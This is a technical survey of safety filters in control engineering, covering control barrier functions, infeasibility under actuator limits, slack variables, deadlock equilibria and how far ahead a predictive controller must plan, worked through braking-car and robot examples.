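Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, tried a two-step test of this kind on a simulated robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and a time step of 0.01 s. The robot had to cross a 10 m square containing ten round obstacles, and it collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on its top speed. Even at 1 m/s, the robot needs 10 cm to stop but travels only 2 cm in the two steps that the test checks. When Kim let the controller set the robot's velocity directly, a one-step test produced no collisions in 100 trials. Success on a robot controlled this way is therefore weak evidence for a method meant to handle momentum.

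A filter can also run out of actions because its constraints conflict. Suppose the model car is 5.9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. After one step it will be 4.9 m from the wall, and it can stop from there only if its speed is at most 9.4 m/s. It must therefore brake at between 6 m/s² and its limit of 10 m/s². Now suppose a truck is following closely, and a second constraint, meant to prevent a rear-end collision, allows braking of at most 4 m/s². No braking level satisfies both constraints.

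Such conflicts are common when one actuator has to satisfy several constraints. A two-wheeled balancing robot has to limit both how far it rolls and how far it leans, using the same motor torque. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, Fikri (2026) calculates the range of torques that satisfies every constraint, along with a reserve that becomes negative when the range is empty. In simulations covering 16 extreme combinations of model error, the reserve stayed positive but fell as low as 0.007 N·m, about 0.6 per cent of the maximum torque.

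Moving obstacles create conflicting constraints even for a robot that can stop at once. In another of Kim's simulations, a filter cut such a robot's collision rate among 20 moving obstacles from 19.4 to 10.8 per cent over 500 episodes. Kim suggests that the remaining collisions came partly from incompatible constraints, and partly from numerical error and the gaps between control updates.

### What a barrier function has to guarantee

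A control barrier function B is a more careful basis for a filter. It marks the states with B(s) ≤ 0 as safe, and must be positive wherever the constraint is violated. The filter then accepts only actions that satisfy

B(next state) ≤ (1 − α) × B(s)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If B is −2 and α is 0.1, for instance, the next value may be at most −1.8. The state can use up a tenth of its remaining margin in each step, so it can approach the edge of the marked set but not cross it.

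This argument works only if, in every marked state, some allowed action satisfies the condition. The marked set must therefore be controlled invariant, and the system must be able to obey the limit on how fast B rises. Kim calls a proposed function a "candidate" barrier function, and drops "candidate" only if the function meets this requirement under the real actuator limits. A common mistake is to choose a candidate based on geometry, such as the distance to an obstacle, and then cite the safety theorem as if it applied. Kim compares this to proving that a system is safe by assuming that a safe controller exists.

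The standard theory makes it easy to overlook that a filter can run out of safe actions. For example, *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) requires an action that satisfies the barrier condition at every safe state, but its definition lets that action be arbitrarily large. *V-OCBF* (2025) notes that the usual guarantees generally assume unlimited actuation, and that a filter with real limits can become infeasible. Learned barrier functions also need to be checked for this. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) describes the heavy computation needed to check them after training as arguably their main drawback. It replaces the exact conditions with simpler ones that are sufficient but not necessary, so the check takes less computation but could fail to confirm a valid barrier.

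For constraints of relative degree two, engineers often use a high-order barrier function, which also limits the speed of approach. In the simplest version, the car's speed may be at most a fixed gain times its distance from the wall. With a gain of 1 per second, a car moving at 10 m/s must be at least 10 m away. To stay within the speed limit as it approaches, it must brake at up to 10 m/s², which it can just manage. With a gain of 2 per second, the car may be as close as 5 m, but it would have to brake at 20 m/s². With the larger gain, the filter counts more states as safe, including some where the brakes are too weak to satisfy the condition.

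Kim measured this effect in the simulation with ten obstacles, again running 100 trials for each setting. The table gives the percentage of trials with a collision, followed by the percentage in which the filter became infeasible.

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 30 / 5 |
| 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 4 | 60 / 8 |
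| 5 | 50 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 74 / 7 |

Most of the collisions happened without the solver reporting infeasibility, so an alarm based on solver failures would have missed them. The zeros in the first row are encouraging, but as Kim says, they don't prove those settings are valid. A hundred trials visit only a small part of the marked set.

### Hand-made certificates for the braking car

Yang and colleagues tested several certificates on a car with the same time step and brakes as the model car. Their controller planned ten steps ahead to minimise braking effort, but in these tests the certificate constrained only the present and next states. (They also varied the number of steps over which the plain distance constraint applied.)

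Their barrier function is B = k × speed² − distance, with α = 0.1. They also tried a safety index, a related kind of certificate, of the form

φ = 0.12 + k × speed − distanceⁿ

A certificate φ marks a state as safe if φ ≤ 0, and the next state must then also have φ ≤ 0. For each certificate, the table compares the shortest distance it marks as safe with the distance the model car needs.

| Speed (m/s) | Needed to stop (m) | Barrier, k = 0.05 (m) | Barrier, k = 0.5 (m) | Index, n = 2, k = 5 (m) | Index, n = 0.5, k = 0.23 (m) |
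| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 50 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 200 | 10.0 | 22.3 |

The barrier with k = 0.5 is sound, except that the 0.1 s step lets the model car overrun by a few millimetres at speeds below 0.2 m/s. It is also very cautious. At 10 m/s it counts a state as safe only if the car is at least 50 m from the wall, nine times the distance the car needs to stop. In the simulations, the car with k = 0.5 started braking immediately, while the car with k = 0.05 kept its speed for a while.

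Yang and colleagues report that the barrier with k = 0.05 marks exactly the recoverable states, which is true in continuous time but only approximately true in steps of 0.1 s. At any speed of at least 1 m/s, full braking still raises B by 0.05 at each step. The car that starts at 5.0 m and 10 m/s cannot stop in time, and because its B is 0, no action passes the filter. With α = 0.1, an action passes only where B is at most −0.5, which at 10 m/s means 5.5 m or more. At 20 m/s, an action still passes at 20.5 m, although the car needs 21 m to stop. Yang and colleagues say they chose α by experiment, without verifying that the condition can always be met.

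The safety index with n = 2 and k = 5 fails more seriously. At the edge of its marked set, full braking must reduce k × speed at least as fast as the approach to the wall reduces distanceⁿ. For these brakes, that gives the rule

n × distanceⁿ⁻¹ × speed ≤ 10k

With n = 2 and k = 5, this rule holds only up to about 5 m/s. For a car 7.1 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the index is −0.29. After one step of full braking, the car is at 6.1 m and 9 m/s, and the index is +7.9. So no action passes the test, although the car could have stopped with 1.6 m to spare. At 20 m/s the index is too permissive, and a car 10.1 m from the wall is marked safe when it needs 21 m to stop. With n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the rule holds at every speed, and the set of states marked safe is close to the recoverable set.

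A filter can therefore be infeasible even when the car can still avoid a violation. This is the case at 7.1 m, where a better certificate would fix the problem. At 5.0 m, the car could only have avoided the violation by braking earlier.

### Checking that an action will always exist

For linear systems with linear constraints, engineers can check a filter before using it. With only one input, each barrier condition sets either a lower or an upper bound on it, and the actuator limits add two more bounds. An action that meets all the bounds exists exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several inputs, under conditions on how the constraints and actuator limits line up. A linear program, a type of optimisation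 problem that can be solved quickly, can then confirm that such an action exists throughout the marked set. If it does, the filter has persistent feasibility, because it also keeps the state in that set.

The first example is an object with a position and a velocity, whose acceleration the controller can set between −2 and 2. One of five constraints requires position + velocity to be at least −1. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the sum is −0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2. With a gain of 1, the sum may fall at a rate of at most 0.2, so the acceleration must be at least 2.6. The original design marks this state as safe, although the acceleration cannot exceed 2.

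To repair the design, they halved the gain that limits velocity in the two constraints that involve only position. This removed the faster states, including the one above, from the marked set. The final gain governs how fast the remaining margin may shrink. They calculated that any common value of at least 7/19 for this gain guarantees an action at every remaining state, and they chose 0.4.

Tuning only the final gain does not always help. The margin is zero at the edge of the marked set, so multiplying it by a larger gain changes nothing. If the actuator is too weak there, the engineer has to change the set.

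In a second example, an aircraft has two inputs, aileron and rudder, and limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. An earlier filter handled only the roll rate and sideslip limits, and the load reached 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. The new filter kept the load to 0.00771 g. This test used a nonlinear simulation, but the filter's guarantee covers the linear design model.

Other methods certify a region without checking every state in it. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which constraints that are compatible at the corners of a region are also compatible throughout it. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that the constraints in one class of nonlinear systems never conflict, but only when the inputs are unlimited.

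A filter's solver can also fail on a problem that has a solution, in which case a safe action is still available and another method may find it. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for whether a solution exists when there is one linear safety condition and each actuator has its own limits. The test sets every actuator to whichever of its limits helps most and checks whether the condition is met. If the condition needs a total effect of 10 and two actuators can contribute at most 6 and 3, no command will work. If the total is large enough, a solution exists, and their algorithm finds the one closest to the proposed command in a bounded number of steps.

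Autenrieb and colleagues compared their new algorithm with standard solvers on 1,920 feasible and 640 infeasible problems. One standard solver failed on seven of the feasible problems, all of which needed the actuators at or very near their limits. The new algorithm solved every feasible problem and identified every infeasible one. Rounding errors can still affect the result close to the boundary between feasible and infeasible problems, so they also describe a stricter check with three possible results: verified feasible, verified infeasible and unresolved. The check does not determine whether the filter will have a solution at the next step.

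### What slack restores and what it gives up

Many engineers avoid an empty set of actions by adding a slack variable, a non-negative number ε that relaxes the safety condition. The filter pays a penalty for using it. If the condition requires braking of at least 6 m/s², the relaxed version requires only

braking + ε ≥ 6

The actuator limits stay fixed because no penalty can make the brakes stronger. The relaxed problem always has a solution. If the condition requires 15 m/s² of braking and the brakes can provide only 10 m/s², a filter with a large enough penalty brakes fully and returns a slack of 5 m/s².

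*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses slack in the safety constraints for fleets of uncrewed boats, which may start too close together or drift closer in wind and currents. The filter relaxes only the constraints that make the problem infeasible, and a high penalty on the slack leads the boats to move apart quickly.

In exchange, the filter loses its guarantee whenever the slack is positive, and the type of penalty affects how often that happens. Suppose the model car is at 5.9 m and 10 m/s, where it must brake at 6 m/s². The controller proposes to coast, and the filter minimises braking² + 100 × ε², where ε is the slack. The filter then brakes at about 5.94 m/s² with a slack of 0.06, even though braking at 6 m/s² was possible and would have kept the state recoverable. The car reaches 4.9 m slightly too fast, and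 even full braking from then on leaves it about 6 mm past the wall.

A larger weight shrinks the error but never removes it, so, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes, positive slack doesn't prove that the original problem was infeasible. A penalty proportional to ε avoids this. In the example, minimising braking² + 12 × ε gives exactly 6 m/s² and no slack, and so does any weight above 12. Schoellig and colleagues give the general result that, for convex problems, a filter with a large enough linear penalty uses slack only when the original problem has no solution.

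A weaker guarantee holds if the slack has a known bound. Suppose α is 0.1, B starts at or below zero and ε never exceeds 0.05. Then B never rises above 0.5, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. If B is in metres, as it is for the car, an extra half-metre of clearance would cover the error. *Power System CBFs* (2026) derives a result of this kind for electricity grids. However, small slack in past runs doesn't establish such a bound.

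With several constraints, the penalties also determine which one the filter relaxes. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) found that slack helped a humanoid robot when the strict filter had no solution. But with poorly tuned weights, the filter may accept a serious safety violation to follow the planned motion more closely.

Slack is also a useful diagnostic. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the frequency and amount of slack separately from the violation rate, because a run can avoid a collision even when the certificate no longer holds. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) compares its method with a relaxed barrier filter on a generative model, which turns random noise into data step by step. The strict conditions became infeasible at some point in every example,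 and the paper takes the resulting need for slack as a sign that the function was not a true barrier function.

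## Why does a system that stays safe get stuck?

A filter that always finds a safe action can still keep a system from reaching its goal. The controller proposes actions that lead towards the goal, and the filter changes each one as little as possible to keep it safe, but neither plans a route around obstacles. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, the smallest safe correction may be to cancel the motion. The system then stops, and because nothing has changed, the filter makes the same correction at every later step. This is a deadlock, and control theorists call the resting state an undesired equilibrium because the controller would have moved the system on from it without the filter.

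### A point behind a round obstacle

In one example, a controller directly sets the velocity of a point in the plane. The point has no momentum, so it can avoid the obstacle from any state outside it. The goal is the origin, and at position x the controller proposes the velocity −x, which would take the point straight to the goal. A round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (2, 0). The filter limits the point's speed towards the obstacle to a fixed multiple of its distance from the obstacle's edge. At the edge this limit is zero, so the point may slide along the edge or move away, but not move inwards.

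At (3, 0) the obstacle lies directly between the point and the goal. The controller proposes the velocity (−3, 0), but the filter only allows velocities whose first component is at least zero, and it picks the one closest to the proposal. The velocity (0, 1) would start the point on its way around the obstacle, but its squared difference from the proposal is 10, compared with 9 for standing still. The filter therefore stops the point, even though the way around the obstacle is open on both sides.

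Now move the point slightly along the edge, by an angle θ measured at the obstacle's centre. Most of the proposed velocity still points into the obstacle, and the filter removes that part. The remaining part runs along the edge, away from (3, 0), with speed 2 sin θ. Since the radius is 1,

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ

A small angle doubles about every 0.35 s. Once the angle reaches 120°, the straight line to the goal no longer enters the obstacle, and the filter stops interfering. A point that starts on the edge 0.001 away from (3, 0) takes about 4 s to reach 120°, and one that starts a billionth away takes about 11 s.

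An equilibrium of this kind is a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. Here only starts exactly on the line behind the obstacle lead to (3, 0), and a random start has zero probability of being on that line. Sensor noise would also push a real robot off it.

Retuning the barrier does not remove the equilibrium. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a filter of this type adds equilibria only on the edge of the safe set, and that their positions do not depend on the barrier function or its gain. With a bounded obstacle in the plane, no continuous controller can bring every safe start to the goal. Some starts must pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and those on the line dividing the two groups do not reach the goal. If all the added equilibria around one such obstacle are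 either saddles or stable, there is exactly one more saddle than there are stable equilibria. The best possible outcome is therefore a single saddle, as in the example.

A proof of safety cannot rule out deadlock, because a controller that always chooses zero velocity also satisfies the constraint from every safe start. Progress, which computer scientists call liveness, needs a separate proof. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) determines whether a group of robots has compatible safe actions, and lists deadlock and liveness as outside its scope.

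### When nearby starts end up there too

The saddle in the example is harmless in practice, but a different controller can make the equilibrium stable. Suppose the goal is still the origin and the obstacle still has radius 1, with its centre at (0, 3). At the point (x, y), the controller now proposes (−6x, −y), so it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as errors along the line to the obstacle. Notomista and Saveriano (2021), in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets*, found in simulation that trajectories converge to (0, 4), the top of the obstacle.

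Two effects compete there. A point displaced sideways by a small distance s is pulled back at speed 6s. But the edge slopes downwards on either side, so part of the downward motion turns into sliding away from the top. The proposed downward speed at the top is 4 and the radius is 1, so this second effect has speed 4s. The pull back wins, and the point returns. In general, for an obstacle of radius r centred at distance d from the goal, the equilibrium is stable if

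sideways gain > forward gain × (d + r) / r

which agrees with the condition that Mestres and colleagues derive for round obstacles. In the first example both gains were 1 and the threshold was 3.

The edge has two saddles, at (0.8, 3.6) and (−0.8, 3.6). A point that reaches the edge between them slides up to the stable equilibrium at (0, 4) and stays there, while a point that reaches the edge further out slides past the obstacle.

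*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) had identified the problem in a related controller, which combines a strict barrier condition with a soft requirement that a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal, keeps falling. With the same gains of 6 and 1 and an obstacle of radius 1.5, the system never reached the goal, even when it started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle. The paper shows that the equilibrium is stable if the level curve of the Lyapunov function bends more sharply there than the obstacle's edge does.

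A dent in the obstacle has the same effect, even when the gains are equal. With the original proposal −x, Mestres and colleagues found a stable equilibrium in the dent of a peanut-shaped obstacle, on the side facing away from the goal. The system can also get stuck with no obstacle in its way. In another of their examples, the safe set is a disc with the goal inside it, and the controller steers the system outwards before bringing it back. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, the controller proposes the velocity (9, 3), which points straight out of the disc. The filter cancels this velocity, so the system stops there, and trajectories that start nearby end at the same point.

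### Circling for ever, or running away

A safe system that fails to reach its goal can keep moving. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example with a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the system spirals towards the origin. With it, one trajectory circles forever on the far side of the ball, at a distance of 0.92 from the axis. This cycle is unstable. Trajectories that start on the ball's surface just inside the circle drift to a stop at (3, 0, 0), while those that start just outside it get round the ball.

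Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, found a stable cycle in a system with three state variables and one linear constraint. The system settles without the safety filter, and the dynamics while the filter is active are also stable on their own, but switching between the two produces an oscillation. Every solution they computed from outside a narrow region around the goal converged to this cycle.

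Their car example shows a worse failure. The filter steers to keep the sideslip, the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction in which it travels, at or below 2°. At 10 m/s every start returns to straight driving. Above 12.9 m/s the filter creates a saddle on the edge of the safe set. At 30 m/s, a car with no sideslip recovers only if its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range the filter steers harder and harder to hold the sideslip within 2°, and the yaw rate grows without limit. The constraint holds throughout, because it does not mention yaw rate. (The model is linear and puts no limit on steering, so it shows how the failure begins rather than how it would end on a road.)

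For linear systems with one linear constraint, an engineer can check for this beforehand. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows that some trajectories diverge if the matrix governing the motion while the filter is active has a positive real eigenvalue, which means that deviations grow in some direction. The paper also gives conditions under which the system returns to the goal from every starting state, and a way to design the nominal controller, whose output the filter corrects, so that these conditions hold.

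### Robots that block each other

Suppose two robots have to swap places and drive straight at each other. Each proposes a velocity towards its own goal, and the filter keeps them at least 1 m apart. At that distance, the filter stops both because moving any closer would violate the constraint. This works like the first example, with one robot's position relative to the other in place of the point. In open space, a slight sideways offset therefore grows and the robots slide round each other, but a doorway or corridor is too narrow for that.

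*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards each robot's goal exactly offsets the push from its neighbours. It proves that the deadlocked states form a non-empty, bounded set on the edge of the safe set, and that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as robots are added. Its method for resolving deadlock runs on each robot separately. The method brought two and three robots to their goals in simulation, and was also tested on Khepera-IV robots. A follow-up, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), identifies controller settings, starting positions and goals that always lead to deadlock.

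Symmetry is the usual cause, so most remedies break it. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) detects robots moving at nearly identical speeds on crossing paths, then changes their speeds so that one clears the crossing before the other arrives. If both are a distance d from the crossing and each has length l, the first must cover d + l while the second covers d, so it must move 1 + l/d times as fast. Early detection makes this correction much smaller. For robots 0.5 m long, the first must be 25 per cent faster at 2 m from the crossing, but twice as fast at 0.5 m. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses the same idea and adjusts speeds only when it detects a likely deadlock.

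*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) instead builds the asymmetry into the controller. A yielding matrix sets how strongly each robot gives way to each of the others. The paper derives conditions on this matrix and the nominal controller that rule out deadlock. The method relies on slack in the barrier condition, which the paper bounds and covers with a larger safety margin. No penalty can remove the part of the slack that comes from the robots' limited braking.

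### Pushing, retuning and training

For a single robot, the simplest remedy is a small random push. This works at a saddle, as the first example showed, but at a stable equilibrium the robot comes back. To free the point stuck at (0, 4), a push would have to carry it past (0.8, 3.6), nearly a full radius along the edge.

Changing the nominal controller can turn the stable equilibrium into a saddle. In that example, lowering the sideways gain from 6 to anything below 4 is enough, though this slows sideways correction. Changing the controller does not always work. Mestres and colleagues constructed a system with one input and a U-shaped obstacle in which the same equilibrium is stable for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. A nonlinear controller might still avoid that equilibrium.

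Reis and colleagues rotate the Lyapunov function as the system nears the obstacle, so that its direction of steepest descent never points straight at the edge. They prove that no equilibrium remains on the edge. They do not prove that the system converges to the goal, though all their simulated trajectories reached it. The proof also assumes a single convex obstacle. Notomista and Saveriano handle several nonconvex obstacles by mapping them to balls, which move and shrink out of the way of the mapped state. Mapping the resulting motion back gives the robot's motion. By their analysis, deadlock remains possible only for a set of configurations with measure zero, like the line behind the round obstacle.

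An engineer can train the controller with the filter in place instead of adjusting gains by hand. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulate the filtered system from 512 sampled starts. They penalise distance from the goal along the way and at the end, so getting stuck incurs a large penalty. They differentiate this penalty through the filter and use the gradient to adjust the controller's gains, the barrier's gain and the weights that determine which correction counts as smallest. They constrain every update to ensure that the controller would still reach the goal if there were no obstacles.

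In a test with one round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable equilibrium on the obstacle's edge, and trajectories from a whole region of starting points got stuck there. After training, every sampled trajectory reached the goal, and the pattern of trajectories suggested that one unstable equilibrium remained, which is the best possible result for this kind of obstacle. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, training replaced three stable equilibria with unstable ones. These results are encouraging, but all the tests used a point in the plane whose velocity is the action, and the evidence of convergence comes from sampled starting points.

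Planning several steps ahead addresses the cause more directly, because a planner can compare a detour with standing still. A short plan is enough at the round obstacle, since any movement along the edge from (3, 0) brings the point closer to the goal. In the dent of the peanut-shaped obstacle, every way out first leads away from the goal, so a planner that scores a plan by its final distance from the goal will stay in the dent unless the plan extends well past the hump.

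### A filter that counts future corrections

A long plan takes time to compute at every step. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, learn the long-term cost in advance and use it in a filter that still chooses only one action at a time. They measure each correction by the squared difference between the applied and proposed actions. A neural network W estimates the smallest total correction from a given state onwards, counting only policies that obey the barrier condition. The filter then adds a second condition to the usual one:

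correction now + W(next state) − W(present state) ≤ ε

If W were exact, the left-hand side would be zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. The slack ε lets the filter violate this second condition, with a penalty. In the tests, the filter minimised half the present correction plus 10 × ε². The barrier condition has no slack, so an error in W can make the filter wasteful but cannot make it accept an action that violates the barrier condition.

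In the tests, a simulated drone had to pass two spherical obstacles over 90 steps of 0.15 s. In one run it started from rest, 14 m from the goal. The proposed action satisfied the barrier condition, so an ordinary filter did not change it. The new filter immediately made a correction of 0.72, which lowered the estimated future cost by 0.70, nearly offsetting the correction. Over the whole run, the new filter's corrections totaled 93.6 and the drone's smallest clearance was 22 cm, compared with 218.0 and 6 cm for the ordinary filter.

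The table gives averages over 100 starts that Autenrieb and colleagues had not used for training or tuning. The second filter also uses a learned value function, but that function ignores the obstacles.

| Method | Mean total correction | Mean computing time per step (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Filter with a value function that ignores obstacles | 188.8 | 0.50 |
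| New filter | 101.3 | 3.31 |
| Planner with a 15-step horizon | 83.8 | 24.97 |

The new filter cut the total by 49.5 per cent, and two more networks trained from different random starting weights cut it by 50.6 and 49.2 per cent. The filter achieved most of the planner's saving in about an eighth of the computing time. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the result is only weak evidence of how W would perform in a new environment.

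All four methods reached the goal from all 100 starts, so the experiment measured wasted effort and did not test escape from deadlock. There is still some reason to expect the method to help with deadlock. At (3, 0) in the first example, corrections add 9 per second to the total for as long as the point stands still, while a detour has a finite total, so an accurate W would favour the detour.

Autenrieb and colleagues prove that the new filter has a solution at a given state exactly when the ordinary one does, so the new filter cannot help when the ordinary filter has no safe action left. Their safety guarantee also assumes a valid barrier.

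## How far ahead must a controller look?

A controller without a valid barrier function can check its plans directly against the constraint. At each step it searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies h ≤ 0 now and at the next n steps, applies the first action, then plans again from the new state. This method is called model predictive control (MPC). Its simplest form ignores everything after step n. A plan can therefore satisfy every constraint and still end at high speed close to an obstacle just beyond the n-step horizon, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes.

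### Five steps are too few

Suppose the model car's planner checks five steps ahead and, among the plans that pass, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared braking. At 5.5 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car can only just stop, and only by braking fully at once. But coasting for five steps would take it to 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 m from the wall, so that plan passes and the planner doesn't brake. One step later the car is at 4.5 m, still moving at 10 m/s, and can no longer stop before the wall.

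Five more steps of coasting would now end 0.5 m beyond the wall. The planner's optimal plan starts by braking at 6.7 m/s², which leaves the car 3.5 m from the wall at 9.3 m/s. From there, no five-step plan avoids the wall. Even if the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at about 5.3 m/s.

Starting further away doesn't help, because at 10 m/s this planner coasts until the wall is less than 5 m away. By the time it brakes, the car can no longer avoid hitting the wall. The table gives the results for other horizons, with the car always starting at 10 m/s.

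| Steps checked | A plan exists from (m) | The car stops in time from (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.0 | never |
| 6 | 4.5 | never |
| 7 | 4.9 | about 5.53 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Seven steps are nearly enough here because the planner minimizes effort. Early braking slows the car for more of the plan than late braking does, so the least-effort plan brakes hardest at the start. A planner whose objective rewards maintaining speed would brake as late as the check allows and would need a longer horizon.

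### Ten steps or eleven

At speeds up to 10 m/s, full braking stops the car within ten steps, so a ten-step plan exists if and only if the state is recoverable. This doesn't guarantee that every ten-step plan is safe to start.

A car is 6.4 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and its planner brakes as late as possible. The car can coast for one step and then brake fully for nine. The predicted distances are 5.4, 4.4, 3.5, 2.7, 2.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0 m, so the plan passes all ten checks, but the car reaches the wall still moving at 1 m/s. After the first action, the car is 5.4 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. That is 10 cm too close to stop, so the planner has no solution at the next step.

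The first action uses one of the ten steps, leaving nine to test the resulting state. With n = 11, ten steps remain for that test, and the planner rejects coasting from 6.4 m. It still allows coasting from 6.5 m, which is safe.

Grüne gives the general rule in *NMPC without terminal constraints* and traces it to earlier work by Kerrigan. As the horizon grows, the set of states with a passing plan can only shrink or stay the same. If it stops shrinking at n₀ steps, then with a horizon of n₀ + 1 steps or more, every first action that the check permits leads to another state with a passing plan. This is because the rest of the plan shows that the new state passes a check of at least n₀ steps, and any state that passes such a check also passes a longer one. Grüne calls this property strong feasibility, because it holds whichever passing plan the controller picks. Recursive feasibility, in his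 usage, requires it only of the optimal plan. The difference matters when a solver runs out of time and returns a plan that satisfies the constraints but isn't optimal.

For the car, the horizon must cover the stopping time plus one step. That means 11 steps at 10 m/s, 21 at 20 m/s and 31 at 30 m/s. With a time step of 0.01 s, the car at 10 m/s would need 101 steps, because braking still takes one second.

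A short horizon can be enough when a system has strong actuators. In one of Grüne's examples, 64 simulated agents move through a plane with three round obstacles while avoiding one another. The planner looks only six steps ahead, or 0.12 s, yet the simulations never became infeasible. The agents have a top speed of 1 and can decelerate at 12, so they can stop in about 0.08 s. Grüne conjectures that the sets of states with a passing plan stop shrinking in this example too, but he didn't check this rigorously.

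In other systems, such as the earlier example of a number that doubles at each step, the sets never stop shrinking, so no finite n exactly separates recoverable states from doomed ones.

### Initial and endless feasibility

Yang and colleagues name the two things that a check can get right or wrong. Here, the check is the condition the planner imposes on its predicted states, and this condition may differ from the real constraint.

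A state is initially feasible if some policy passes the check from there. It is endlessly feasible if it is initially feasible and every later state is too, whichever passing policy the controller follows at each step. The definition covers all passing policies because the choice among them depends on the objective, and the guarantee should hold for any objective. A policy is endlessly feasible at a state if it passes the check there and at every state it later reaches.

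With n = 10, the state at 6.4 m and 10 m/s is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible, because the late-braking plan meets the constraints for ten steps but leads to a state where a later violation is unavoidable. The least-effort policy is endlessly feasible from the same state because it brakes fully in the first step. The car is then at 5.4 m and 9 m/s, and needs only 4.5 m to stop. From 9 m/s, a ten-step horizon ensures endless feasibility for any objective.

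Yang and colleagues then compare two checks, neither stricter than requiring the real constraint to hold forever. They prove that the weaker check accepts at least as many states now, but that no more states are endlessly feasible under it than under the stricter one. Under either check, every endlessly feasible state is recoverable, and every recoverable state passes the check.

A weaker check accepts more plans, so more states have at least one passing plan. But a state is endlessly feasible only if none of its passing plans leads to a state with no passing plan, and accepting more plans makes it more likely that one of them does. For a car moving at 10 m/s, the five-step check accepts a distance of 4.0 m from the wall, while the eleven-step check rejects anything closer than 5.5 m. Grüne's rule guarantees the choices made under the five-step check only up to 4 m/s, and those made under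 the eleven-step check up to 10 m/s.

The theorem covers tightening a check only up to the real constraint. Tightening it beyond that may enlarge or shrink the persistently feasible region.

In their braking tests, Yang and colleagues also replaced the certificates with the plain distance constraint, which the ten-step planner enforced only for the first n steps. They ran the planner from each state to see whether the car crashed. With short horizons, some cars that started in recoverable states hit the obstacle, while the check accepted other states that were already doomed. As n increased, the two regions moved towards each other, and at n = 10 both almost matched the recoverable set. (They drew the boundary of that set from the continuous-time formula, so an exact match was not to be expected.)

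In one run with a five-step planner, the car's path departs from the planned path at the second and third steps, because each new plan includes a stretch of road that the previous one did not. From the fourth step on, the two paths coincide again, because the car is already braking as hard as it can and there are no choices left to revise. The braking started too late to prevent a violation.

A longer horizon in the check helps only once the policy has learned to satisfy the check. Yang and colleagues also trained a neural-network policy under the ten-step check. After 10 training iterations, the policy still crashed when it started at high speeds, but after 10,000 its feasible regions were close to the planner's.

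The horizon test gave the same pattern on a unicycle, a vehicle that can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 45 degrees per second. The unicycle drove at 1 m/s towards a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m and could swerve as well as brake. Short horizons led to collisions, and longer ones made more starting states safe.

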